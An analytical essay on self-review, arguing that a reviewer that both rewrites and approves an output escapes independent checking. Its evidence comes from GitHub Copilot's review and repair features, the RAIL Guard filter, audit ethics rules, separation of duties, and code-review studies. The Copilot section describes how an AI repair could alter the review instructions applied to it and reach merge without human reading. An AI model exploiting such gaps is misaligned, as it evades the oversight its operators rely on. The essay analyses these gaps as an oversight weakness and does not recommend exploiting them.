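# Risks of letting a safety reviewer rewrite the content it approves

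## What does it mean for a reviewer to rewrite and approve the same output?

Review is a check that one party makes on another's work before anyone relies on it. Editors read articles before a newspaper prints them, engineers read a colleague's code before it goes into the product, and companies that run AI systems often have a second model or a person check a model's answer before the user sees it. The producer is the person or model that makes the work, and the reviewer is the one that checks it for faults. The original is the output as the producer delivered it, and the final version is the output that goes out after any changes by the reviewer.

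A reviewer can have up to three powers: judging whether an output has faults, changing the output, and approving it, which allows a message to be sent, code to be merged or a command to be run. Different people often hold these powers. For example, a fact-checker judges an article but does not decide whether to print it, and a copy editor changes sentences but does not make the final decision to publish. A verdict-only reviewer can pass, reject or comment on an output but cannot change it. A rewriting reviewer can change the output and then approve the changed version.

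A reviewer that finds a fault often knows how to fix it, and doing so saves the time of sending the work back, but rewriting can also introduce faults. Any reviewer can make a false acceptance, by judging a faulty output sound, or a false rejection, by judging a sound output faulty. The catch rate is the share of faulty originals that the reviewer recognises as faulty. If the reviewer only gives a verdict, a false rejection usually causes delay. But a reviewer that rewrites goes on to "repair" the sound output and may cause a regression, where a sound original becomes a faulty final version.

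### From verdict to rewrite

Suppose a model drafts a reply telling a patient to take a painkiller every four hours, and the leaflet says every six.

When a reviewer who can only approve or reject turns down a draft, the producer writes another, and the reviewer reads that one too. The reviewer may still miss something, but the patient only sees text that someone other than its writer has read.

If the reviewer may also comment, it can note that the interval is wrong. The producer still writes the correction, so commenting changes little. But busy reviewers sometimes approve on the understanding that the producer will fix a small point afterwards, and then the producer's last edit goes out unread.

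When a reviewer suggests a change, they write the replacement text, such as "every six hours", and the producer accepts or declines it. The two have swapped roles for those three words, since the reviewer wrote them and the producer is their only checker. This is a check only if the producer reads the suggestion before accepting or declining it.

In a full rewrite followed by approval, the reviewer corrects the interval, tidies the paragraph around it, drops the warning about alcohol in the process, and then approves the result. The reviewer checked the original independently, but no one independent has checked the reviewer's own changes, including what it removed.

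When a reviewer both rewrites a reply and approves it, no one else checks the rewrite. If the reviewer hands the rewrite to someone else for approval, it is in effect a second producer, and the reply still gets an independent check. A reviewer that rereads its own rewrite will catch some slips, but a misunderstanding that led to a bad edit may well remain on the second reading. Auditors call the risk of misjudging one's own work the self-review threat. Security engineers guard against it with separation of duties, the rule that no single person or system may both carry out an action and authorise it.

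### One pull request through Copilot

Software development has a working example of this, or something very close to one. Many software teams keep their code on GitHub. A developer who wants to change a project there opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that stays on a separate branch of the code until someone merges it into the main version. Many projects require a set number of approvals before merging. GitHub's Copilot family of AI coding tools includes Copilot code review, which reads pull requests, and Copilot cloud agent, which writes code in the background.

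When a developer asks Copilot to review a pull request, it usually posts its comments in less than thirty seconds, according to GitHub's user guide. Each comment has a severity label and, where possible, a suggested change that the developer can apply with a couple of clicks. The developer can reply to a comment, but Copilot does not process the reply and may repeat the comment in its next review. So a developer who thinks Copilot has misread the code cannot dispute the comment with it there.

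The "Fix with Copilot" button next to the comment opens a dialog where the developer chooses a model, adds instructions, and decides whether to apply the change to the existing pull request or a new one, according to GitHub's *Easily apply Copilot code review feedback with Copilot cloud agent* (2026). Another button sends the agent several comments at once. The cloud agent then writes and pushes the repair. In GitHub's documented procedure for changes to an existing pull request, it also asks the developer for a review.

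Copilot's default has changed from suggesting edits to rewriting the author's pull request. In the design GitHub (2025) announced in October 2025, the agent put its changes in a separate pull request, and the original stayed untouched until the author merged them. By March 2026, according to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026), the agent edited the existing pull request unless the user asked for a separate one.

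Copilot could review code before it could approve it. An older version of GitHub's guide said that Copilot always left a comment, never an approval. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count towards the required number of approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* sets out the limits. The function is off by default. Administrators can control it for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository (one project's store of code), and they can restrict which file paths Copilot may approve. If anyone pushes new commits (saved changes) after Copilot has approved, the approval lapses and Copilot has to review again.

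That last limit closes one of the gaps described above, since nobody can slip in an edit after approval. But it doesn't restrict who wrote the content Copilot approves. Copilot can comment on a change, and the cloud agent can then commit a repair. Any earlier approval lapses, but when the developer requests a fresh review, Copilot reads a repair that it wrote itself. This leaves open whether Copilot may approve that repair.

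GitHub's guide covers the repair button and the approval function on the same page and states no exception for code from the cloud agent. The documented rules therefore don't prevent the reviewer from approving that code. This is weaker evidence than explicit permission, because GitHub could enforce an exclusion in the settings or the software without mentioning it in the guide. In a separate change, GitHub extended full reviews to pull requests that the cloud agent opens, which had previously received only a limited review when the request was automatic.

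GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) says that since September 2026, Copilot has resolved its own comments when it finds on a second review that a new commit has addressed them. The same product can therefore raise an objection, write the fix and close the objection.

It is less clear whether that makes it one *reviewer*. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents, users cannot change the models that review code, but they can pick the model that writes the repair. Different models may well do the two jobs, which is a weaker form of self-approval than one model approving its own text in a single session. However, Copilot code review takes a project's custom review instructions from the branch under review, and the cloud agent can write to that branch, so a repair could in principle change the standards that Copilot then applies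 to it. An administrator can limit this risk by keeping the instruction files outside the paths that Copilot may approve.

A person normally merges a pull request, and GitHub tells administrators that Copilot in the cloud cannot. But according to GitHub, the desktop app has a feature called Agent Merge. Once a person switches it on, Copilot can fix whatever blocks a pull request, including issues raised in review comments, and merge it as soon as GitHub's rules allow. In a repository that requires one approval and accepts Copilot's, a change could in principle go from objection to merge without any person reading the fix. Product documentation doesn't show how many teams work this way. Copilot's approvals are still in public preview, and GitHub advises adding careful human review to Copilot's.

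### A filter that rewrites failing answers

Safety filters for chatbots mostly block bad answers, but *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) describes one that repairs them. An evaluator scores each answer from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions, including safety, privacy, reliability and transparency. If the score falls below a threshold, a separate safety-tuned model receives the evaluator's feedback on each dimension and rewrites the answer. The evaluator then scores the new version, and the loop repeats if it fails, up to three times in the experiments. In another mode, the model that wrote the original answer receives the feedback and does the rewriting. Both modes keep a history of the versions.

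Verma and colleagues tested the loop on 4,276 answers from four commercial models, of which 426 (10.0%) scored below the 7.0 threshold. They then compared three ways to handle the failures.

| Method | Failing answers brought above the threshold | Mean usefulness afterwards (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Block and retry, without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Original model rewrites, with feedback | 60.3% | 4.78 |
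| Separate safety model rewrites, with feedback | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The 96.9% measures how well the rewriter satisfied the evaluator, because the same evaluator told it what to fix and then graded the result. The figure may still be a strong case for rewriting, but it may not show how many answers became sound. The average score after these rewrites was 7.24, not far above the passing threshold. A language model outside the loop rated the answers less useful after rewriting. Its rating fell from 4.70 to 3.65, a drop of 22.3% that the loop's own score did not reflect.

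There is also some doubt about what the evaluator counts as a failure. Only 0.9% of answers fell short on safety, while 93.0% fell short on transparency, which covers practices such as citing sources. Most of the 426 answers therefore failed for reasons other than danger. The system's fast and thorough evaluation modes correlated only moderately (0.456), and Verma and colleagues call for a study that compares the scores with human judgement.

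The warning about "regression" concerns 21 answers that got worse when the original model rewrote them. They make up 12.4% of the 169 answers that never reached the threshold under that model's rewriting, but about 5% of all 426 answers. They are not regressions in the sense defined above, because they had all failed before being rewritten. The experiment sent no passing answers to the rewriters, so we can't tell from it how often a rewrite spoils an answer that the evaluator had rated sound.

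### When a person edits the draft

People can also rewrite and approve the same AI draft. When someone gives Copilot a coding task, the cloud agent opens a pull request and asks that person to review it. The person can ask for changes or "push commits directly to the branch", according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. If the repository requires approvals, this person's approval does not count, and someone else must review the pull request. The guide to Copilot's own approvals contains no similar rule for repairs by the cloud agent. If the repository requires no approvals, the person can correct the draft and merge it without anyone else reading the corrections.

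Anyone who fixes a sentence in an AI-written letter and then sends it has both rewritten and approved the same output. This is usually harmless and often improves the letter. It becomes a problem when an organisation counts the step as human review, because the person checked the AI's draft but nobody checked the person's changes.

### What may go missing

Letting a reviewer rewrite the content it approves can weaken the review in several ways, though a given system may have only some of these problems. The most obvious is a loss of independence, because no one but the reviewer who wrote the final version has examined it. A reviewer that expects to fix the text could also read the original less strictly, or go easy on its own changes.

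Replacing a bad output with a clean version can also hide the original failure. Good records prevent this, and both systems above keep some. RAIL Guard keeps its earlier versions, and the cloud agent's commits name Copilot as author and link to a log of the session.

When a reviewer rewrites the output it approves, the people evaluating and training the producer also lose a signal they need. If they judge the producer by the final output, they are measuring the producer and the reviewer together, and may credit the producer with the reviewer's repairs. If they train the producer on those final versions, they need to know which words it wrote.

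## Why do auditors and security engineers keep doing and checking apart?

Auditing and computer security both have long-standing rules against people approving their own work. The auditors' rule is mainly meant to prevent honest misjudgement, while the security engineers' rule is aimed more at fraud and intrusion. Both are relevant to a reviewer that rewrites an output and then approves it.

### The auditor's rule

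An auditor examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. Audit firms also sell other work, such as tax advice, valuations and IT systems, which the profession calls non-assurance services. If a firm values a client's factory and later audits the accounts containing that valuation, the audit team has to decide whether its colleagues got the figure right.

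The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes an ethics code that professional bodies around the world adopt. One of them, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, reproduces the current edition in *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026). The code defines the self-review threat as the danger that an accountant will not "appropriately evaluate the results of a previous judgment" while relying on that judgement for a current task. The definition also covers judgements by anyone else in the same firm, so a firm cannot avoid the threat by giving a valuation to one employee and the audit to another. It does not assume dishonesty, and the code lists the influence of financial interests separately, as a self-interest threat.

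Before selling a service to an audit client, a firm has to check whether the results could feed into the client's accounting records, financial controls or financial statements, and whether the audit team would then evaluate or rely on the firm's own work. If there is a risk of both, the service might create a self-review threat.

IESBA's *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021) bars a firm from providing any service that might create a self-review threat if the audit client is a public interest entity, which usually means a listed company, a bank or an insurer. IESBA holds that no safeguard can reduce the threat to an acceptable level for these clients, because the public expects more independence from their auditors. A firm may still do routine bookkeeping for smaller clients, such as calculating depreciation once the client has chosen the method and the asset's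 useful life. It must deal with any serious threat that results, for instance by giving the bookkeeping to staff outside the audit team.

The ban became stricter during drafting. IESBA's *Proposed Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2020) would have barred services that "will" create a self-review threat, while the final text bars those that "might". IESBA's staff explain in a set of questions and answers, *Revised Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2022), that the ban now applies even when the risk is remote because a firm could wrongly conclude that no threat would arise. The ban took effect for audits of financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2022.

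Auditors usually care about materiality, meaning whether an amount is large enough to affect the decisions of people who read the accounts. The older code let firms provide some services to public interest entities if the effect on the accounts was immaterial. IESBA proposed removing that exception after critics objected that it left the decision to each firm and could lead to inconsistent practice. Under the present rule, once a firm finds that a service might create a self-review threat, the size of the effect makes no difference. Arguably, a firm that judges its own contribution too small to matter is already reviewing its own work, and so is a safety reviewer who judges their own edit too small to matter.

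The rule still lets an auditor who finds an error propose an adjusting entry, even to a listed company, but only management can decide on the correction and make it. ACCA's text applies the same rules when a firm uses technology to provide the service, or sells technology that provides it.

### Two keys

In computer security the idea goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one. Different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the principle applies to computers, and their examples include bank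 safe-deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the powers the job requires. A reviewer who judges a text needs to be able to read it, but not to change it. They offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look but may turn out to be fine.

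Clark, of MIT, and Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, brought the accountants' version of this separation into computing in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that security research had concentrated on the military problem of keeping secrets and neglected the commercial problem of keeping records correct. Their proposal rested on separation of duties, an audit trail and "well-formed transactions", which let users change data only through approved procedures, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, the record of a meeting held that October to discuss the proposal.

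The standard example of keeping doing and checking apart is a purchase. One employee authorises the order, another records that the goods arrived, and a third authorises the payment. The employees would have to conspire to make the company pay for goods that never arrived. Clark and Wilson applied the same separation to software, so that whoever certifies a procedure as correct may not also run it.

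People can switch roles under separation of duties. A clerk can prepare payment vouchers at some times and issue cheques at others, as long as they never issue a cheque for a voucher they prepared. A reviewer could likewise rewrite some outputs and approve others, but the system would have to track who wrote what. GitHub does this when it does not count a person's approval of a pull request they asked Copilot to create.

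The current US standard for separation of duties lets each organisation choose which duties to separate. The standard is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US standards agency, NIST, which last updated it in August 2025. The control's text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-5 Separation Of Duties*, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to set access rights to match. The stated aim is to prevent abuse of privileges and to make malicious acts harder without collusion. NIST's guidance gives one firm example: staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. A company could comply with AC-5 and still let reviewers approve their own edits, if it had not listed editing and approving as duties to separate.

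### How a fault gets past a checker

The two traditions share a piece of arithmetic. A fault reaches the user if the writer introduces it and the checker then misses it:

chance that a fault escapes = a × m

Here a is the chance that the writer introduces a fault, and m is the chance that the checker misses a fault that is there. The formula holds for any checker, but m depends on who the checker is. When the writer is also the checker, one misunderstanding can cause both the fault and the failure to notice it. Suppose a reviewer correcting the dose in a reply to a patient has the wrong leaflet open. The reviewer changes the interval to match that leaflet, rereads the sentence against it, and finds that the two agree. Rereading is better at catching slips, such as typing "every sixty hours".

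Suppose a writer produces 1,000 texts and 100 of them contain a fault, so a is 0.10. Half of the faults are slips and half are misunderstandings. An independent checker misses 30% of each kind. A writer checking their own work also misses 30% of the slips, but misses 90% of the misunderstandings.

| Who checks | Slips missed, of 50 | Misunderstandings missed, of 50 | m | Faulty texts released, of 1,000 |
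|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else | 15 | 15 | 0.30 | 30 |
| The writer | 15 | 45 | 0.60 | 60 |

With these invented figures, self-checking doubles the number of faults that get through. It still stops 40 of the 100, so it is better than no check.

The risk of letting a reviewer approve its own rewrites grows with the amount of text it rewrites. Suppose an independent reviewer reads 1,000 originals, of which 100 are faulty, and catches 70. If it rewrites only those 70 and introduces faults at the same 10% rate, it creates seven new ones. About four of the seven get through if it approves its own rewrites, compared with about two if someone else checks them. That difference is small next to the 30 faulty originals the reviewer missed. But if the reviewer polishes all 1,000 texts, it introduces 100 new faults, and 60 get through under self-approval instead of 30 when someone else checks.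 Light, targeted editing may therefore add very little risk.

The formula doesn't account for how the writer and the checker affect each other's behaviour. A writer who knows that someone will check may take less care, which raises a, and a checker who trusts the writer may skim, which raises m. Separating the two jobs could therefore help less than the formula predicts.

### What happened when researchers looked

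The evidence that auditors do worse audits when they also sell the client other services is weaker than the strict rules suggest. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared companies that had restated their accounts (corrected figures already published) with similar companies that had not. They used detailed fee data for 1995 to 2000, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors in the United States from selling several of these services to the companies they audit. If self-review did serious damage, companies that paid their auditor to design their financial information systems should have restated more often, because the auditor later relied on those systems. Kinney and colleagues found no significant link between restatements and fees for this design work or for internal audit work. Restatements were more common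 where companies paid their auditor more for unspecified services, and less common where they paid more for tax services.

Larcker and Richardson's *Fees Paid to Audit Firms, Accrual Choices, and Corporate Governance* (2004) also found mixed results. The data covered more than 5,000 firm-years (one company in one year) from 2000 and 2001, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners*. The study examined accruals, the parts of reported profit based on accounting estimates rather than cash received or paid, because unusually large accruals can be a sign of manipulation. Companies where non-audit work made up a higher share of the auditor's fees had larger accruals, but this pattern came from about 8.5% of the sample. Higher fees overall went with smaller accruals.

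Some later work points the other way. Koh, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, in *Non-Audit Services and Financial Reporting Quality*, used fee data from 1978 to 1980 and found better earnings quality where auditors also sold other services, especially information services. They explain that the auditor learned things about the client that helped the audit. In the formula, that would mean doing the work lowered m. However, Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer (2021), in *The Distraction Effect of Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality in offices that put more emphasis on selling non-audit services. They attribute this to divided attention, which is a different problem from self-review.

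These studies make it hard to believe that self-review was doing serious damage to audits on a large scale before the bans, but they can't rule out a moderate effect. Companies chose which services to buy, so the buyers may have differed from the rest in other ways. Fees measure the auditor's financial dependence on the client at least as much as they measure self-review. Restatements are also a poor measure here, because a company restates only after someone has found the error. If an auditor keeps overlooking a colleague's mistake, there is no restatement, and the data can't distinguish that auditor from one with nothing to find.

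Under the four-eyes principle, two people must agree before a decision takes effect. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with a bribery game in which an official could take a payment and favour the briber at other people's expense. In one version a single participant played the official, and in another two participants decided together. The pairs behaved more corruptly than the individuals because, as their messages showed, arguments about profit crowded out arguments about the harm to others.

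In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015), pairs of players rolled dice in private. The first player rolled and reported a number, and the second saw that report before rolling and reporting their own. Both earned money if the numbers matched. Honest pairs would match in about one round out of six, but these pairs reported matches in about four out of five.

In both games the second person gained from the wrongdoing, so the experiments mainly show that adding a second person does little to prevent wrongdoing when both people benefit from it. The results apply less to a reviewer with no stake in the output, but they do matter where an organisation rewards producer and reviewer for the same thing, such as the number of outputs they release.

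Double-checking in hospitals is the closest comparison for honest mistakes. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) reviewed thirteen studies of the practice and rated only three as good quality. Of those, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. No study had measured harm to patients.

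*Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021) then reported on 298 nurses who were observed giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose, and a reviewer who did not know how the doses had been checked compared them with the patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. For these, double-checking had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

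The way the nurses checked probably explains this result. In 92.5% of the cases where a check was required, it was "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could sway the second, for instance by reading out the calculated dose. Often only one of the two nurses did the calculation. Only 36 doses, or 1%, got an independent check. So the study is good evidence that primed checks add little, but almost no evidence about independent ones. Where policy left the choice to the nurses, double-checked doses did have fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71). That may be because nurses who choose to check are more careful anyway, or because they check more attentively when it isn't required.

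A randomised trial gives a more direct estimate of m. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass and colleagues (2018) had 43 pairs of nurses care for a simulated patient and planted two errors. With a single check, 9% caught a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, and 54% caught a wrong vial. With a double-check, 33% caught the wrong dose and 100% caught the wrong vial. The trial was small and its margins of error are very wide, but it suggests that a second check can catch much more when it is actually done. It also suggests that two people can both miss an error when finding it takes a hard calculation, since two-thirds of the double-checks missed the wrong dose.

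The hospital evidence fits the formula better than the auditing evidence does. It supports separating doing from checking, provided the second person forms their own judgement. Adding a person who relies on the first one's reasoning barely changes m.

### How far this carries over to a rewriting reviewer

A rewriting reviewer closely fits the auditors' definition, because it makes a judgement when it changes the text and relies on that judgement when it approves the result. Under a strict reading of the auditors' broad idea of "self", a company's reviewing and repairing tools would count as one firm checking its own work even if they ran on different models. That may be too strict for software, because two models from different developers could have less in common than two accountants who trained in the same office. Two copies of one model are less clearly independent. They can have separate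 accounts and access rights, which satisfies a rule about keys, and still misread the same leaflet in the same way.

The comparison is weakest for small edits. A set of accounts contains many judgements, some of which outsiders can't easily test, whereas anyone with the right leaflet can check "every six hours" in seconds. A ban designed for listed companies would be excessive for a corrected typo. But somebody has to decide which edits are small, and the reviewer who dropped the alcohol warning while tidying a paragraph presumably thought that edit was small too.

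An AI reviewer also earns no fee and has no client to lose. Much of the research on auditors is about that kind of pressure, so its results, reassuring or not, transfer poorly to AI. But the lack of a fee removes only the self-interest threat. A reviewer with nothing to gain can still repeat its own misunderstanding, and some language models also rate their own text generously. Unlike an auditor, an AI reviewer can start the approval in a fresh session with no memory of having made the edit. This removes any commitment to the earlier reasoning, but not a misconception that the model acquired in training.

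A second model can also read a short reply in seconds, whereas each double-check in the children's hospital took 6.4 minutes on average and a second audit firm would be far more expensive. This makes it harder to justify skipping the independent check to save time or money. The nurses' experience suggests that the check could still fail if the second model receives the edit together with the first reviewer's explanation of why it is right, because that makes it a primed check.

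## How many faults do reviewers catch in practice?

The value of an independent check depends on m, the chance that the checker misses a fault. Software researchers have estimated m directly by comparing the errors reviewers found with those that turned up later. They have also looked for indirect evidence by testing whether code that nobody else reviewed later has more bugs. In a more recent experiment, researchers planted errors in AI-written drafts and counted how many the doctors checking them missed.

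### Fagan's inspections

In 1976 Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* set out a formal procedure for reviewing programs at IBM. A team of about four people inspects a design or a piece of code. The team usually consists of the designer, the programmer, a tester, and a moderator, who preferably comes from an unrelated project. Each member first studies the material alone. The team then meets, and one member, usually the programmer, talks through every piece of logic while the others look for errors. The moderator records and classifies each error, then moves on.

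The team does not fix faults or look for solutions during the meeting, because Fagan held that a team works best with "only one objective at a time", but the moderator notes any obvious solution. The designer or programmer makes the repairs afterwards, and the moderator checks that they have dealt with every item. If the repairs changed more than 5% of the material, the whole team inspects all of it again. If they changed less than 5%, the moderator can check the repairs alone or call the team back.

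Fagan's inspectors were therefore close to verdict-only reviewers. The procedure required someone other than the repairer to check every repair, however small, and the 5% threshold only determined how many people checked it.

Fagan measured the share of a product's errors that inspections found. In a 4,439-line program at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 38 errors per thousand lines and unit testing found another 8. Acceptance testing and six months of use found none, so the inspections had caught 82% of the known errors. In a systems programming case, they caught about two-thirds of the errors reported during development. Both figures combine a design inspection with a later code inspection, and Fagan notes that in the systems case each inspection caught less on its own.

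The 82% is probably too high because it leaves out errors that nobody has found. If the Aetna program contained another ten errors per thousand lines that did not show up in six months of use, the true figure would be 68%. Fagan himself warned that IBM's results could not represent every situation. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) cites a later estimate by Boehm and Basili that reviews catch 60% of defects.

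The effect of the ban on solutions is less clear. Fagan compared inspections with walk-throughs, in which the author runs the session and the group discusses alternative designs as well as errors. In later testing, the inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than the code from walk-throughs. But inspections also had trained moderators, checklists and a follow-up step, any of which could explain the difference.

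Review meetings may not have been essential for finding defects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) reports that Votta found reviewers spotted most defects while preparing alone, and that Johnson and Tjahjono found no significant difference in detection between reviews with and without a meeting. These findings are encouraging for any system that relies on a single reviewer, human or AI.

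### Code that only its author approved

Most teams have since replaced formal inspections with lighter online reviews. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) asked whether the quality of these reviews was related to the number of bugs. They studied four releases from three large open-source projects: Qt (an application framework), VTK (3D graphics) and ITK (image analysis). All three used Gerrit, a review tool that records who approved each change and what reviewers wrote about it.

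McIntosh and colleagues analyzed code by component, meaning one directory. The outcome was the number of bugs in a component that developers fixed in the six months after release. Coverage was the share of changes to a component that were reviewed. Participation was measured in three ways: the share of changes approved only by their author, the share approved faster than 200 lines an hour, and the share that no other team member commented on.

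Self-approval is the closest of these to a reviewer approving its own rewrite. McIntosh and colleagues treat self-approved changes as essentially unreviewed, because an author who submits code for review already believes it is ready.

They fitted a linear regression to each release:

bugs after release = β₀ + β₁ × size + β₂ × earlier bugs + … + βₖ × review measure

The regression estimates each weight β from the data. The other terms covered the complexity of the code, how much of it had changed, how scattered the changes were, and how many people had written it. McIntosh and colleagues removed measures that overlapped too much with others, then tested whether leaving out each remaining measure made the fit significantly worse. To separate the effect of participation from that of coverage, they studied participation only in components where every change had been reviewed. Only 8 of VTK's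 170 components qualified, too few to analyse.

| Review measure | Qt 5.0.0 | Qt 5.1.0 | VTK 5.10.0 | ITK 4.3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More changes reviewed | Fewer bugs | No clear link | Fewer bugs | No clear link |
| More changes approved only by their author | More bugs | No clear link | Too little data | No clear link |
| More changes reviewed hastily | No clear link | More bugs | Too little data | No clear link |
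| More changes without discussion | More bugs | More bugs | Too little data | More bugs |

The paper's best-known result is that low review coverage is associated with up to two additional bugs per component, and low participation with up to five. To get these numbers, McIntosh and colleagues took a hypothetical component with median values for every measure, varied one review measure, and rounded the predicted number of bugs up to the next whole number. In Qt 5.0.0, the prediction reached one bug when fewer than 60% of changes had been reviewed, and two when fewer than 6% had.

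The figure of "up to five" bugs applies only to self-approval in Qt 5.0.0. It is the top of the curve for that release, for components where only the author had approved at least 84% of the changes. Five bugs would put a component among roughly the worst 5% in that release. But because of rounding, "five" could mean barely more than four, and self-approval had no clear link with bugs in the project's next release. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the usual effect of self-approval.

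Lack of discussion was a more consistent warning sign, with a significant link in all three releases that had enough data. Whether someone else engages with a change may matter more than who approves it.

The coverage results are also fragile, because a simpler comparison using the paper's own counts disagrees with the regression in both releases. In Qt 5.0.0, the regression found a link, but 18% of fully reviewed components had bugs after release, against 23% of the rest, which was not a significant difference. In Qt 5.1.0, the regression found no link, but 11% of fully reviewed components had bugs, against 35% of the rest, which was a highly significant difference.

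### The same measures at Sony Mobile and in Chrome

In 2016 Shimagaki, Kamei, McIntosh and colleagues, in *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review*, repeated the analysis on a Sony Mobile smartphone system that about 1,000 developers had worked on. Few components had more than one bug after release, so the researchers predicted only whether a component had any. Neither review coverage, self-approval, hasty reviews nor discussion length improved the prediction. This may be partly because Sony's developers often discussed changes in person, which Gerrit does not record.

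A different kind of self-checking was, however, linked to bugs. At Sony, a change needed a positive score from a reviewer and another from someone who had tested it, and sometimes the only tester was the author. Components with more self-tested changes were more likely to have bugs (p = 0.012). In interviews, four out of five teams admitted that an author's own perspective influences the test. Shimagaki and colleagues explain that authors can confirm that a program does what they intended, but are badly placed to test uses they did not intend. Of the 23 senior developers who gave an opinion, 20 agreed that self-testing could be biased.

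We would expect this if authors tend to miss their own misunderstandings. Two other engineers told the researchers that rereading their own code in the browser, where it looked different, helped them catch easy mistakes, which fits the idea that self-checking works better on slips. Still, the statistical evidence is modest. The measure is the number of self-tested changes rather than their share of all changes, so a component with many changes will tend to score high whoever does most of the testing. The regression's controls for size and activity may not remove all of that effect.

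One engineer defended self-testing, arguing that nobody else on the team understood the whole system from the hardware up to the app. An independent checker who doesn't understand the work may miss a larger share of its faults (a higher m) than its author would.

In *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?* (2020), Krutauz, Dey and colleagues reanalysed the original Qt data, which McIntosh gave them, and added six releases of Google's Chrome browser. They compared how much of the variation in bugs their models explained with and without the review measures. The models explained 62% with the measures and 61% without them for Qt 5.0, and 66% and 64% for Qt 5.1. In Chrome the difference was at most two percentage points. Self-approval had little effect in Qt, and the review measures that looked important changed from one release to the next. A component's size,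 its earlier bugs and the number of people who had worked on it were better predictors of bugs. When the researchers consulted McIntosh about the results, he said he did not believe that review measures could dominate these traditional ones.

This seriously weakens the original estimates, but it doesn't show that review is useless. Google requires a review of every change to Chrome, and about 90% of the Qt components in the 2014 data were fully reviewed, which leaves little unreviewed code for comparison. Bavota and Russo (2015), in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, looked at individual changes in three open-source systems and got a clearer result. According to Shimagaki and colleagues, they found that unreviewed code was twice as likely to introduce defects.

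### Why these data cannot settle cause

Krutauz and colleagues reported that in Chrome 39, directories with fewer than ten reviews had an 18% chance of a bug after release, compared with 70% for directories with 36 or more. Developers change some parts of a program far more often than others, and every change brings both a review and a chance of a new bug, so the correlation doesn't show that reviews cause bugs.

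The same kind of problem can create a link between self-approval and bugs or hide one. If a team loses interest in an old component, its few remaining maintainers may approve their own changes because nobody else will review them, and the component may have bugs because it is neglected. McIntosh and colleagues found something like this in Qt, where several components that kept old programs working had no discussion of more than 90% of their changes. They suggest that the team had shifted its attention to newer features. By contrast, a well-run team might let its best programmers approve their own trivial fixes, which would make self-approval look safe even if it would be dangerous for anyone else.

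Statistical controls help only partly. Earlier bugs are one of the strongest predictors of later ones, so a regression has to account for them. But if weak review caused some of those earlier bugs, holding them constant removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

Krutauz and colleagues tried to untangle this with a Bayesian network, which maps how measures depend on each other instead of putting them all into one equation. In the combined data from Qt and Chrome, no review measure had a direct link to bugs after release. Modules with more self-approved changes had more earlier bugs, which were associated with more later ones. Self-approval might have contributed to the earlier bugs and, through them, the later ones, or it might have been more common in troubled modules. Krutauz and colleagues make no causal claim either way.

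An experiment could measure how many bugs independent review prevents by randomly assigning some changes to an independent approver and others to their own author, then counting the bugs in each group. Without one, we can reasonably believe that independent review prevents some bugs, but we can't tell how many from the observational studies.

Even a reliable estimate for self-approved code would need adjusting before it applied to a rewriting reviewer. The self-approved Qt changes had no approval except their author's, whereas a rewriting reviewer has at least read the original independently. The Qt results are therefore a fair comparison for a full rewrite, but they would overstate the risk of a small correction.

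### Most findings are not functional faults

Catch rates also depend on what counts as a fault. Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 defects from nine industrial code reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. They defined a defect as anything the review team agreed fell short of good quality. About 75% of the defects were problems such as confusing names or poor structure, which make code harder to understand and change but don't affect the software's visible behavior.

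*Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* covers more than 1,400 changes that developers made during review in two projects, and again about three-quarters concerned maintainability. At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed and interviewed developers and managers and sorted hundreds of review comments. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing, but the reviews were less about defects than people expected. The reviews also spread knowledge and kept team members aware of each other's work.

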